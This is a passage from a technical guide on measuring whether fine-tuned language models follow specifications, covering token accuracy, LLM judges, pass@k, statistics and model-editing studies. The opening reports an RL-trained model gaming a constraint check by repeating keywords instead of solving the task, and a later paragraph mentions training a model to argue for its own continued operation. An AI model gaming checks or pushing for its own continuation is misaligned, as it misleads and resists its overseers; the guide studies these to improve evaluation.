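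Passing the check doesn't guarantee that the model did the task. Pyatkin and colleagues give an example from a model that RL had pushed too far towards satisfying constraints. The prompt contained a pricing problem for a flower shop and required certain keywords. The model repeated the keywords in bold, over and over, instead of working out the price. A check that covers only the constraints would pass this answer, so the check has to cover the task as well.

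### Finding the cause of a gap

Before looking for causes, the developer should confirm that both measurements used the same model. Apart from rare cases where rounding changes which of two nearly tied tokens ranks first, the share of answers with every token correct under teacher forcing must equal the share that the model reproduces word for word under greedy decoding, as explained in the previous section. Both shares are easy to compute. Any other difference between them means that the two measurements were set up differently, for example with a different chat template, adapter or decoding setting.

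Once the shares agree, the source of the earlier tokens (the prefix), the stopping rule, the criterion and the prompt can still explain why token accuracy is high but the compliance rate is low. The developer starts from the deployment test, changes one of these four, records the compliance rate and restores the original setting before changing the next, because the effects don't simply add up. For example, a trailing "Hope this helps!" does no harm under a criterion that ignores text after the JSON, so a developer who changed both the stopping rule and the criterion couldn't tell which one mattered.

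Changing the criterion is the test that takes the least compute, because it reuses the saved answers. If nearly all the answers pass a format-only check but many fail the full specification, the model is filling in wrong values.

Changing the prefix shows whether the model never learned a skill or loses it after its own mistakes. The developer supplies the reference text up to the order number and lets the model write the rest. If the model still gets the number wrong, earlier errors are not the cause, and more practice at recovering from them won't help. If it gets the number right after the reference text but wrong after its own, an earlier mistake is causing the error.

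To test the stopping rule, the developer can cut each saved answer where the JSON object closes and check it again, then regenerate any answer that hit the token limit, using a higher limit. If compliance rises a lot after cutting, the model is writing compliant answers and then failing to stop.

The prompt may affect compliance more than developers expect. In the recipe study, the fine-tuned model left out all five ingredients for 89.7% of dishes when the prompt asked what it would personally use, and for 93.7% when the prompt asked for a recipe in the training wording. Pyatkin and colleagues found a much larger difference with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model they had trained with RL. It scored 45.9% on IFBench when the constraint came with the task, but 71.7% when the constraint came in a later message asking the model to rewrite an existing answer. If compliance is high with the training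 prompt and low with the deployment prompt, the developer can change the deployment prompt or add its wording to the training data.

### When a language model is the judge

No simple program can check whether a note to a customer is polite, so developers often ask another language model, known as an LLM judge, and confirm on a small sample that it usually agrees with people. That check isn't enough to show that the judge's scores are reliable for comparing checkpoints.

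Suppose two checkpoints each write 100 answers, and 80 of each checkpoint's answers comply. The judge is right about all of them except ten noncompliant answers from the second checkpoint, which it marks as compliant because they are long. It agrees with human raters on 190 of the 200 answers, or 95%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, is about 0.83, a level conventionally called "almost perfect". Yet the judge's scores put compliance at 80% for the first checkpoint and 90% for the second, although the true rate is 80% for both.

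*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) measured this problem in simulations. For pass-or-fail scores, higher agreement reduced false findings but never eliminated them. For scores on a scale such as 1 to 5, the risk of false findings was highest when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90 and returned to normal only above 0.99.

A correction is available if people label a random sample of the same answers. The method is prediction-powered inference, and in its simplest form the corrected compliance rate is

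$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(h_j - f_j)$$

where $f$ is the judge's score (1 for a pass, 0 for a fail), $h$ is the human label, $N$ is the number of answers and $n$ is the number that people labelled. If the judge passes 92% of 1,000 answers, and on 100 labelled ones it passes 91 where people pass 84, the corrected rate is 92% − 7%, or 85%. The version that Arawjo uses also gives a poor judge less weight. If the squared correlation between judge and human scores is 0.4, the judge makes each human label worth about one and a half labels. Below 0.2, Arawjo advises against using the judge at all. The correction is valid only if the labelled sample is random, so a developer who labels only the answers that look suspicious can't use it.

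The two ways to get a verdict from a judge resemble the two ways of testing the model itself. The judge can write out its reasoning, and a program then finds the conclusion. Or the software can skip generation and compare the probabilities of two permitted first tokens, such as X and Y. The second method is much faster and always yields a verdict, even if the judge would have begun with some other word.

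In *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) compared the first-token method with written verdicts on small open models that had to choose the better of two responses. They showed every pair in both orders. A judge that gives the same label both times has picked a position rather than a response, which the researchers call a flip. The prompt asked for exactly one character, but three Qwen3 judges, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, failed to open with a verdict in at least one order for 12% to 49% of pairs. On 924 such pairs, the first-token method produced flips 89.7% of the time, compared with 47.5% for the written verdicts. When the first-token method flipped, it almost always chose whichever response came first.

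Even when the first token looks like a verdict, it may not match the judge's conclusion. In 0% to 5.5% of the cases checked, depending on the judge, the response opened with one letter but concluded with the other. Small changes also had unexpected effects. When the researchers replaced the labels X and Y with 1 and 2, the share of pairs for which the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge opened with a verdict in both orders rose from 51% to 68%.

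These errors mostly affected the measured position bias. The judges' accuracy against known correct answers changed by less than one percentage point in seven of the ten set-ups, and by 6.7 points in the worst. That is reassuring if you only need an average score, but a 6.7-point error could still reverse the ranking of two similar checkpoints. Villuri and colleagues suggest reading the first token and generating a full answer only where the judge wouldn't have opened with a verdict. In their tests, this avoided 85.5% of the generation.

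Their study also shows how a token limit that looks generous for one model may truncate a smaller model's output. They gave each judge 500 tokens to reach a verdict and retried with 1,500 if it gave none. The retry settled 95% of the remaining cases for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge but only 54% for the 1.7-billion-parameter one.

The first-token shortcut can also mislead when the tested model's task is to choose between options. If the email model must answer "approve" or "deny", comparing the probabilities of those two words always produces one of them, even if the model would have started its response with "Based on your email". Evaluators have to let the model generate its response to see what the receiving program will get.

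### Several answers to one prompt

Under sampling, a model may comply on one attempt and fail on the next. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ answers to the same prompt is correct. Chen and colleagues estimate it by generating $n$ answers, with $n$ at least as large as $k$, counting the $c$ correct ones and computing

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

for each prompt, then averaging over prompts. The fraction is the probability that $k$ answers drawn from the $n$ without replacement are all wrong. Suppose the email model writes ten answers and three comply. For $k=5$, there are 21 ways to choose five answers from the seven bad ones and 252 ways to choose five from all ten, so pass@5 is $1 - 21/252$, or 92%.

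Chen and colleagues show that estimates computed directly from the observed success rate are biased downwards. With a rate of 30%, this method gives $1 - 0.7^5$, or 83%. The binomial coefficients in the unbiased estimator become very large when $n$ is large, so code usually multiplies a short series of fractions instead. *HLS-Eval* (2025), a benchmark for hardware design, includes a three-line function for this. The estimator assumes that the answers are independent samples for one prompt. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) criticises evaluations that set $n$ to the number of test cases run on a single answer, which is unrelated to the number of attempts.

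Pass@k describes a deployed system only if that system makes $k$ attempts and can recognise a good one. A fine-tuned version of Codex solved 37.7% of problems with one attempt. With 100 attempts, it produced at least one working program for 77.5% of them. When Chen and colleagues instead picked the one program with the highest average token log-probability, without running the tests, it worked for 44.5% of problems. Retrying until the JSON is valid helps an email system with format errors but not with wrong order numbers.

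The best temperature also depends on $k$. For a Codex model with 679 million parameters, it was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. The higher temperature helps pass@100 because it produces more varied answers, and only one has to be right. A developer who reports both at one temperature will understate at least one of them. Kang and colleagues generated 256 answers per problem to estimate pass@64, which they use to forecast a model's performance after RL.

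### How many prompts, and how many training runs

A compliance rate from 100 prompts is a rough estimate. The usual interval, the rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, is unreliable for small tests. In simulations from *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025), nominal 95% intervals of this kind contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions. If a model passes all 20 prompts in a test, the interval shrinks to a single point at 100%, even though 20 passes can't show that the model always complies.

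Bowyer and colleagues and Arawjo both recommend the Wilson interval for a single pass rate. If $c$ of $n$ answers comply, it is

$$\frac{2c + z^2 \pm z\sqrt{z^2 + 4c\,(1 - c/n)}}{2(n + z^2)}$$

with $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence. For 90 compliant answers in 100, it runs from about 83% to 94%. The same 90% on 30 prompts gives 74% to 97%, and on 1,000 prompts 88% to 92%. For 20 out of 20, the interval is 84% to 100%. Arawjo also warns against bootstrapping (repeatedly resampling the results) with fewer than 100 prompts, because the intervals usually come out too narrow.

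The formula assumes independent prompts. Ten sampled answers to each of 100 emails violate that assumption, as do 1,000 emails made by filling names into ten templates. Bowyer and colleagues found that both ordinary and Wilson intervals fail on grouped questions like these, and they provide a method that models the groups.

To compare two checkpoints, the developer should run both on the same prompts and apply McNemar's test, which uses only the prompts where they disagree. If the checkpoints are equally good, each disagreement is as likely to favour one as the other. Suppose one checkpoint complies on 90 of 100 prompts and the other on 96. If the better one gains six prompts and loses none, the probability of a split at least this uneven by chance is $2 \times 0.5^6$, or 0.03. If it gains ten and loses four, the totals are the same but the probability is 0.18, which is weak evidence of a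 difference. With fewer than six disagreements, the exact test can't give a probability below the usual threshold of 0.05.

Arawjo prefers a variant of McNemar's test called mid-p, which is less conservative because it counts only half the probability of the observed split. For an interval on the difference between two checkpoints, Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian method, but in Arawjo's later simulations an older formula by Bonett and Price had better worst-case coverage and ran much faster. If an LLM judge supplied the scores, neither version of McNemar's test corrects for the judge's bias, and Arawjo's software uses a corrected paired t-test instead.

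None of these methods accounts for random variation between training runs. Two runs that differ only in the random seed, which sets the order of the examples, among other things, can produce models with different compliance rates. In the recipe study, the compliance rates of three SFT runs had a standard deviation of 0.6 points, whereas three RL runs averaged 91.7% with a standard deviation of 5.1 points. McNemar's test on one pair of runs found no significant difference ($p = 0.61$). A standard 95% interval for the mean of the three RL runs would extend almost 13 points either side, beyond 100%, so three seeds are too few to estimate the mean precisely for a method this variable.

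How researchers summarise the runs also affects the reported score. Kang and colleagues repeated RL at least four times for each set-up, evaluated several checkpoints and reported the best result. This is a reasonable way to estimate how well a set-up can perform, but a developer who does only one run should expect a lower score.

### A worked example

The figures below are invented. They are for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, tested on 200 held-out emails with the 120-token reference answers described earlier. The specification requires the output to be valid JSON with no other text, and to contain the right order number and refund flag. The base model already follows instructions, so the same chat template works at all three checkpoints. Brackets contain 95% Wilson intervals.

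| Invented results | Base | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token accuracy, all tokens | 53.6% | 95.4% | 89.7% |
| Token accuracy, template (34 tokens) | 70.0% | 99.5% | 99.4% |
| Token accuracy, polite note (80 tokens) | 45.0% | 94.0% | 85.0% |
| Token accuracy, decisive (6 tokens) | 75.0% | 90.0% | 97.0% |
| Word-for-word match, greedy | 0% | 22% | 3% |
| Format-only compliance, greedy | 12% | 98% | 99% |
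| Full compliance, greedy | 8% (5–13%) | 68% (61–74%) | 91% (86–94%) |
| Full compliance after stripping code marks | 59% | 68% | 91% |
| Pass@8, from 16 sampled answers | 30% | 90% | 96% |
| Answers cut off at the token limit | 3% | 0.5% | 0% |

The base model's compliance is only 8%, but it usually wraps the JSON in Markdown code fences. Once the developer strips them, compliance rises to 59%. Much of the improvement from SFT here came from removing those fences, which a few lines of code could also have done.

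After SFT, token accuracy is 95.4% and compliance is 68%. Almost every answer has the right format, so the failures come from wrong values, such as an incorrect order number or refund flag. Under teacher forcing, where the model always sees the correct preceding tokens, it gets all six decisive tokens right in 69% of the answers, nearly the same as its compliance rate. Its own earlier mistakes therefore explain very little of the gap between token accuracy and compliance.

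RL then lowers token accuracy by almost six points and raises compliance by 23 points. The reward in this example checks the JSON and the two values but does not check the note, so the model has drifted from the reference wording. A developer who chose by token accuracy would keep the SFT checkpoint. On the same 200 emails, the RL checkpoint complies on 52 where the SFT checkpoint fails, and fails on six where the SFT checkpoint complies. McNemar's test gives a probability far below 0.001 for this split, so the RL checkpoint is almost certainly the better of the two on emails like these. Finding out whether RL would help as much in another run requires repeating the training with other seeds.

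## Controlled tests that change only how the model is scored

The closest thing to a controlled comparison on real models comes from model editing, which changes individual facts in a trained model without retraining all of it. For example, an edit might teach a model that Grete Stern was married to Horacio Coppola. Papers on editing methods had reported success rates of around 96%. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) scored the same edited models differently and got success rates less than half as high on two of three test sets.

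The researchers applied six editing methods to three open models, Llama-2-7b-chat, Mistral-7b and Llama-3-8b, and made each edit to a fresh copy of the original model so that edits couldn't interfere with one another. They took 10,000 facts from each of two established test sets, ZsRE and CounterFact, and the rest from QAEdit, which they built from three question-answering datasets. From QAEdit they used only questions the unedited model had answered wrongly, which left more than 10,000 for each model.

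Of the six methods, FT-M has the most relevant results here because it is a small-scale version of SFT. It uses the same loss, but it trains on one question and answer at a time and adjusts only selected weights.

### The same models under two scoring methods

The usual editing evaluation gives the model the question exactly as it appeared in training, supplies the correct earlier tokens as the model predicts each new one, and stops at the length of the reference answer. The score is token accuracy, the share of predicted tokens that match the reference. Yang and colleagues' "real-world evaluation" instead puts a short instruction before the question and lets the model write until it produces a stop token, such as a full stop or a line break. GPT-4o-mini then judges whether the answer is correct, which gives a compliance rate for a specification that requires a correct answer with no added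 errors.

| | ZsRE | CounterFact | QAEdit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All methods and models, token accuracy | 95.6% | 96.5% | 95.6% |
| All methods and models, compliance | 43.8% | 55.7% | 38.9% |
| FT-M, token accuracy (every model) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| FT-M on Llama-2-7b-chat, compliance | 56.2% | 86.7% | 61.1% |
| FT-M on Mistral-7b, compliance | 44.1% | 73.3% | 56.2% |
| FT-M on Llama-3-8b, compliance | 70.6% | 91.6% | 56.0% |

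FT-M had perfect token accuracy in all nine combinations of model and test set, but its compliance ranged from 44% to 92%, so token accuracy could not predict which combinations would have higher compliance. Compliance was also far below token accuracy on the two older test sets, so harder questions can't explain the gap.

Editing looks worse in the averages than in FT-M's results alone, partly because the averages include GRACE, whose compliance never exceeded 3.6%. GRACE keeps edits in a separate memory and retrieves them when a matching question arrives.

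### How much teacher forcing contributes

The two evaluations differ in the prompt, the source of the earlier tokens, the stopping rule and the metric. To separate their effects, Yang and colleagues ran further tests on Llama-3-8b with 3,000 QAEdit facts. They left out MEND, one of the six methods, because it doesn't work with that model.

The next table isolates the effect of teacher forcing. For all four rows, the output is cut at the reference length and scored by counting matching tokens. Within each pair of rows, the only difference is whether the earlier tokens come from the reference or from the model. ROME and MEMIT find and overwrite the weights that seem to hold a fact, while WISE, like GRACE, adds a memory for edits.

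| Prompt and earlier tokens | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only, teacher forcing | 100% | 98.5% | 96.5% | 99.8% | 90.8% |
| Question only, free generation | 100% | 96.7% | 92.9% | 99.6% | 76.5% |
| With instruction, teacher forcing | 93.7% | 93.0% | 90.7% | 41.2% | 83.8% |
| With instruction, free generation | 80.0% | 85.1% | 78.6% | 3.6% | 59.2% |

When the prompt is only the training question, FT-M gets every token right under teacher forcing, so its freely generated answers are also correct. Adding just the instruction "Please answer the question" and a question-and-answer layout makes it miss 6.3% of the tokens under teacher forcing and 20% in free generation. A wrong token early in a name tends to make the rest of it wrong too.

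GRACE's fall from 41.2% to 3.6% suggests that a token accuracy of around 40% can mean almost nothing. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence from an unedited 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. The model answered 2,000 ZsRE questions, and another model sorted the answers by whether they agreed with the reference. Token accuracy was 40.6% where the answer agreed and 37.6% where it didn't, so it barely depended on whether the model knew the fact.

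Part of the explanation is that some tokens are easy to predict whatever the question. Given "Massachusetts", a model will probably predict "Institute of Technology" even if it hasn't learned where the person works. The score for known facts is also low because the model words its answers differently from the reference. Even when the model's answer agreed with the reference, it matched every reference token only 0.5% of the time.

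### How much the stopping rule contributes

Teacher forcing also fixes the length of the answer, because scoring ends where the reference does. Yang and colleagues tested this separately by judging freely generated answers twice, once cut at the reference length and once left to end naturally. When the prompt contained only the question, FT-M scored 100% on the cut answers and 20.2% on the full ones. So in about four out of five cases, the model wrote the right answer and then added text that made the judge reject it.

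Some additions were repetitions, such as "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" given several times in answer to a question about the first Nobel Prize in physics. Others were irrelevant or false. Asked when April Fools' Day ends at noon, one model gave the expected "April 1st" and then added "ends at noon on April 2nd".

The reference answers in this test can't have included an end token that the model had to predict, because a model with perfect token accuracy would have predicted it and stopped. FT-M's 100% token accuracy therefore shows that it predicts the words of the answer, but not whether it stops after them.

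The size of this loss also depends on the specification. The judge is instructed to mark a repeated answer as incorrect. A program that reads only the first name in the output would accept the Röntgen answer, but no simple rule for truncating the output would be reliable for every answer when the length of the correct one is unknown.

The published scores cover each step between the two evaluations, with one thing changed at a time. The table shows how much each method's score changes at each step, in percentage points.

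| Step | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token accuracy, question only | 100% | 98.5% | 96.5% | 99.8% | 90.8% |
| Add the instruction | −6.3 | −5.5 | −5.8 | −58.6 | −7.0 |
| Replace teacher forcing with free generation | −13.7 | −7.9 | −12.1 | −37.6 | −24.6 |
| Replace token match with the judge | −4.9 | −6.8 | −8.2 | −3.3 | −11.0 |
| Let the answer end naturally | −22.3 | −22.7 | −17.5 | −0.3 | −37.4 |
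| Compliance | 52.8% | 55.6% | 52.9% | 0% | 10.8% |

When the changes are made in this order, switching to natural stopping lowers the score more than replacing teacher forcing with free generation for every method except GRACE, whose score is already near zero by the last step. For FT-M, natural stopping accounts for 47% of the total drop and free generation for 29%. The paper's abstract, however, singles out teacher forcing.

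Those shares depend on the order of the steps. Without the instruction, free generation does not lower FT-M's score, but natural stopping lowers it by 79.8 points. The instruction makes the model less accurate but more likely to stop in time, so FT-M's final score is higher with it (52.8%) than without it (20.2%).

### Editing studies since 2025

Some later papers have adopted free generation but not always the rest of the real-world evaluation. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) describes a widely used test that is even weaker. It counts an edit as successful if the new answer has a lower average loss than the old one, even if the model would write neither. *HoReN* (2026) has the model generate freely but fixes the output at the reference length and counts matching tokens. FT-M with the question alone would still score 100% under that rule.

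*Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (Jung, Son and Lim, 2026) reports both free-generation and teacher-forced scores, and treats free generation as a core metric. The researchers made a long series of edits to one model and tested it at the end. On Llama 3.1 8B, the existing method AlphaEdit scored 91.2% under teacher forcing and 60.4% in free generation on facts from MQuAKE, another editing test set.

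On Qwen2.5-7B, AlphaEdit had higher teacher-forced token accuracy than GLIME, the method the paper proposes (98.6% against 95.8%), but scored much lower in free generation (20.1% against 77.2%). Choosing the edited model with the higher token accuracy would therefore have meant choosing the one that answered correctly about a quarter as often.

These gaps also reflect differences between the tests other than teacher forcing. The free-generation test puts the question in a chat template and passes any answer that contains the reference within 16 tokens, even if it has extra words. Jung and colleagues list one WISE output, "Canada" repeated five times, as a failure although it contains the correct answer. When they had GPT-4o judge GLIME's answers on Llama 3.1 8B, GLIME's score fell from 83.0% to 77.5%.

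Free generation sometimes gave the higher score. On rephrased questions, GLIME on Qwen2.5-7B scored 71.6% under teacher forcing and 81.2% in free generation. Differences in wording between GLIME's answers and the reference answers may explain the gap. For example, one of GLIME's answers was "Frank R. Strayer is a citizen of Canada", which contains the reference answer, "Canada", but doesn't begin with it.

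Token accuracy can also miss damage to the rest of the model. Liu and colleagues edited 2,000 ZsRE facts into Llama 3, using values that spanned four orders of magnitude for a setting that protects unrelated knowledge. On unrelated questions, token accuracy stayed between 38.5% and 43.4%, and it was lowest before any editing. Meanwhile, the model's top choice for the first token stayed the same on 82.6% of questions with the strongest protection, but on only 29.4% with the weakest. A different first token isn't necessarily the start of a worse answer, since the edits may have taught the model to reply with just a name, but token accuracy hardly reflected this large change in behaviour.

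Free generation also misses some failures if every test question resembles the training questions. In *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026) edited 1,000 facts into Llama-3-8B-Instruct. With a method called RLEdit, the model scored 93.6% under teacher forcing and wrote the exact new answer 72.5% of the time in free generation. When a multiple-choice question included the old and new answers as options, it picked the new one only 41.9% of the time, compared with 33.7% for the unedited model.

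### How far the results apply to supervised fine-tuning

Yang and colleagues describe their paper as proof that the evaluation problems exist, not as an exhaustive assessment. For SFT, the FT-M results similarly prove only that a model trained with the SFT loss can have perfect token accuracy on a question and still give an unacceptable answer. The size of the gap is much less likely to generalize.

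SFT should make the stopping failure rarer if the training answers include the end token, because the model then learns when to stop. Masking the end token by mistake would recreate the conditions of the FT-M test.

Answer length probably has the opposite effect. According to Gu and colleagues, the answers in most editing datasets are typically shorter than five tokens, so nearly every token matters. In a 120-token SFT answer, easy tokens and early mistakes can widen the gap more, and the editing experiments provide little evidence about answers of that length.

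Training on one fact at a time also differs from SFT, which passes repeatedly over thousands of examples. The difference matters most when edits accumulate. After 1,000 consecutive QAEdit edits, FT-M on Llama-3-8b still had 92.5% token accuracy, but its compliance was 22.9%. *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up with the same lead author, traced much of the problem with sequential edits to the training order. FT-M normally trains on each fact until the model has memorised it before moving to the next, so later facts overwrite earlier ones.

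The follow-up instead applied FT-M to 1,000 ZsRE facts with ordinary training, making several passes over the whole set. Success in free generation rose from 75.3% to 99.7% on Llama-3-8B, from 41.1% to 100% on Mistral-7B and from 58.7% to 99.8% on Qwen2.5-7B. Fine-tuning at this scale can therefore produce models that write what they were trained to write, and the poor results for sequential FT-M are not a reliable guide to how SFT will perform.

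Those scores are for the training questions, but a developer using SFT needs the model to handle new prompts. The follow-up's improved method, which also chooses more carefully which weights to train, reached about 99% on 3,000 ZsRE facts for all three models when the questions were worded as in training. When the same questions were rephrased, success was 75.8% for Llama-3-8B, 74.4% for Qwen2.5-7B and 49.6% for Mistral-7B. The models generated freely in both tests, so these losses come from the change of wording.

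## Controlled fine-tuning experiments: what supervised training teaches small models

The editing tests changed only how the model was scored. Researchers can change the training examples or the training method instead, and score every model the same way, to test more directly whether SFT teaches a behaviour or only what the examples look like.

### Ten worked solutions

In *The Emperor’s New Reasoning*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on only ten worked maths solutions written by a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. They also made several faulty sets of ten solutions, trained a fresh copy of the model on each set and tested every copy on five collections of maths problems.

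| Ten training examples | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 37.8% |
| Correct worked solutions | 64.0% |
| Worked solutions with wrong final answers | 62.6% |
| Worked solutions with shuffled steps | 52.4% |
| Worked solutions with garbled characters | 51.6% |
| Worked steps paired with a mismatched solution | 46.7% |
| Final answers only | 8.3% |

Training on examples with wrong answers produced 94% of the gain from training on correct ones. Ten examples are also far too few to teach much maths. Yang and colleagues conclude that the model could already solve these problems and that supervised fine-tuning mainly taught it a format.

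"Format" here means the whole step-by-step procedure, including the box around the final answer. This format is part of the behaviour the task requires, because a model that writes out its intermediate results can use them to work out the next ones. Training on final answers alone removed those steps, and the score on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, fell from 59.4% to 2.6%.

The content of the examples also mattered. The mismatched examples kept their step-by-step layout but helped less than shuffled or garbled ones. On MATH-500, a set of 500 harder problems, the mismatched examples lowered the score from 54.2% to 48.4%.

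Five repeat runs, each using a different random set of ten examples, averaged 81.0% on MATH-500 with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, so the choice of examples made little difference. The size of the improvement is less certain on some tests. For College Math, the paper lists the untrained model's score as 21.6% in one table and 37.5% in another. The trained model scored 47.9%, so SFT added about 26 or 10 points, depending on the table.

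More data brought almost no improvement. The average score on four of the tests was 62.4% with two examples from each source of problems, 65.3% with ten and 64.2% with 2,500. The researchers take this as a sign that models learn the format quickly and then stop improving. But the model that wrote the examples scored only 66.8%, so imitating it could hardly have raised the score much.

### The same examples in other models

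Training other models on ten solutions from the same teacher produced very different gains. The average score over six tests rose from 24.1% to 46.9% for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, from 42.4% to 53.0% for the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, and from 3.6% to 11.2% for Llama-3.1-8B. DeepSeek-Math-7B and Mistral-7B each gained less than half a percentage point.

Yang and colleagues suggest that weaker models can't learn the format from so few examples, and that very large ones have little left to gain from it. The second explanation doesn't fit Llama-3.1-70B, which rose only from 15.0% to 16.7%, while its developers' instruction-tuned version scored 41.1%. The training method may be partly responsible for the small gain. For models above 7 billion parameters, the researchers switched to LoRA but apparently kept the same learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update. That rate was nearly 30 times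 lower than the one in the recipe study, which also used LoRA.

The choice of teacher also mattered. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 34.5% before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on ten solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, lowered its average to 31.2%, even though the solutions were correct and well formatted. Fine-tuning on solutions by a model from its own family raised it to 57.3%. The researchers think DeepSeek-R1's long solutions were too unlike the text the smaller model normally writes.

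### A rule that the examples left open

Even a simple formatting habit can fail to carry over to new prompts. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) wanted Qwen3-4B to put its final answer to any question inside `\boxed{}`. They fine-tuned it with LoRA on maths questions with boxed answers, then asked it for things like gift advice, facts and technical instructions. The model boxed 10.3% of these answers.

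The training examples fit two rules, "box maths answers" and "box all answers". Both rules give the same output on held-out maths problems, so token accuracy and compliance on those problems could not show which rule the model had learned, and telling them apart would require prompts from outside maths.

De la Fuente and Conmy then put the sentence "I always put my final answer in \boxed{}" at the start of every training answer, and boxing outside maths rose to 94.5%. When they kept that sentence but left the boxed answer out of the loss, so that training never directly reinforced the tokens that determine compliance, the rate was 97.4%. The model seems to have learned to write the sentence and then act on it. This complicates the proposal to improve SFT by giving decisive tokens more weight, because the useful training signal here came from other tokens.

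But this explanation is incomplete. A neutral sentence that described the question as one of a larger set, without mentioning boxes, produced 62.5%. Other filler sentences produced as little as 21.5%, and the researchers don't know why any of them worked.

Their other experiments support the point about teachers. They trained Qwen3.5-4B to show concern for animal welfare and, separately, to argue for its own continued operation. Both traits were stronger when GPT-4.1 wrote the reasoning in the training examples than when the Qwen model rewrote the same material itself, but the model also lost more accuracy on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. A developer who measured only the traits would have chosen the GPT-4.1 version and missed the larger loss in accuracy.

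### Valid JSON for an impossible power grid

*Can Large Language Models Reason and Optimize Under Constraints?* (Bernier, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2026) reports a clearer case of SFT teaching a model what an answer should look like but not how to solve the problem. The task, optimal power flow, is to run an electricity grid at the lowest cost without breaking its physical limits. The prompt describes the grid in JSON, and the model must return JSON with each generator's output and the voltage at each bus (a junction where lines and equipment connect).

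The researchers used LoRA to fine-tune two models with 8 billion parameters and one with 32 billion on solutions from a conventional solver. They report that SFT produced more parsable answers and brought the numbers closer to the solver's, although the fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B never produced a parsable answer on a grid with 118 buses. The share of constraints satisfied stayed at around 55–60%.

That figure combines three kinds of check. Each generator must stay within its power limits, each voltage must stay within its range, and the power entering and leaving each bus must balance. A model can pass the limit checks by writing typical values, and these models passed nearly all of them before any fine-tuning. The balance checks are much harder because the values must be consistent with each other. Balance checks make up about 40% of the total, so a model that fails all of them and passes everything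 else scores about 60%.

| Balance checks passed | 14 buses, before SFT | 14 buses, after | 30 buses, before SFT | 30 buses, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.0% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 2.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 2.8% | 1.9% | 0.2% | 4.2% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 1.2% | 1.4% | 0.1% | 2.5% |

A plan for a grid complies only if every bus balances. Bernier and colleagues don't report how many plans complied, but the share can't exceed the average share of balanced buses, because each fully balanced plan counts as 100% in that average. After SFT, at most 4.2% of the readable answers from any of these models complied, and possibly none did. A reader who saw only the combined score would think the models were more than half right.

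Like token accuracy, the numerical error in this study measures closeness to a reference answer. A plan can be close to the solver's and still fail, because a small error in one voltage can upset the balance at that bus and its neighbours.

The scores before and after SFT aren't perfectly comparable, because the researchers left unreadable answers out of the constraint scores. When a model learns to write valid JSON, its score includes answers that would previously have been left out. The prompt also affected the format. On the 14-bus grid, the fine-tuned Qwen3 8B wrote valid answers 99.3% of the time when the prompt included worked examples and 32.8% of the time when it didn't, even though it was trained on prompts without examples.

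SFT may have failed here because the task requires calculations that the models can't do reliably without tools, a limitation the researchers acknowledge. If so, more examples of finished solutions wouldn't help much.

Bernier and colleagues applied GRPO to different starting models, which had 8 billion parameters and had already learned to write long reasoning from DeepSeek-R1. The reward was 0.5 for valid JSON plus the fraction of constraints satisfied. A valid answer that passed only the easy checks would therefore earn about 1.1 out of 1.5.

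On the 30-bus grid, the Llama-based model passed 24.6% of balance checks after GRPO, up from 10.6%. It still passed 17.8% with one power line disconnected, a situation outside its training data. But on the 14-bus grid, its pass rate fell from 3.9% to 1.4%. The Qwen-based model's pass rate changed by little more than a percentage point on either grid. The Llama-based model was already far ahead of plain Llama 3.1 8B before GRPO, so its higher final score doesn't show that GRPO is the better training method.

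### Recipes without five ingredients

SFT did teach the required behaviour in *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, the recipe study by Arin Agarwal. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct first wrote a recipe for each of 900 dishes. A program then replaced five banned ingredients wherever they appeared, for example changing butter to olive oil and sugar to maple syrup. The training prompts never mentioned a ban. SFT on the edited recipes raised compliance from 4.0% to 89.7%, as described earlier.

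This way of making training data could produce a large gap between token accuracy and compliance before training starts. The reference recipes were the model's own text with a few words changed, so the model could probably predict most of their tokens before training, even though it complied for only 4% of dishes. Agarwal reports no token accuracy, so this is a guess.

Agarwal also trained separate copies of the original model with GRPO. The model wrote eight recipes for each of 300 dishes, and the reward for each recipe was the fraction of the five ingredients it left out. Compliance was about as high as after SFT, but three further tests showed other changes.

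| Test on 100 new dishes | Untrained | SFT | GRPO | GRPO with a context-dependent reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves out all five when asked what it would use itself | 4.0% | 89.7% | 91.7% | 3.0% |
| Names at least one when asked what a chef would use | 93.0% | 35.7% | 13.7% | 91.0% |
| Ingredients it lists as ones it avoids, out of five | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.76 |
| Names at least one when told that it avoids some | 65.0% | 19.0% | 18.7% | 65.0% |

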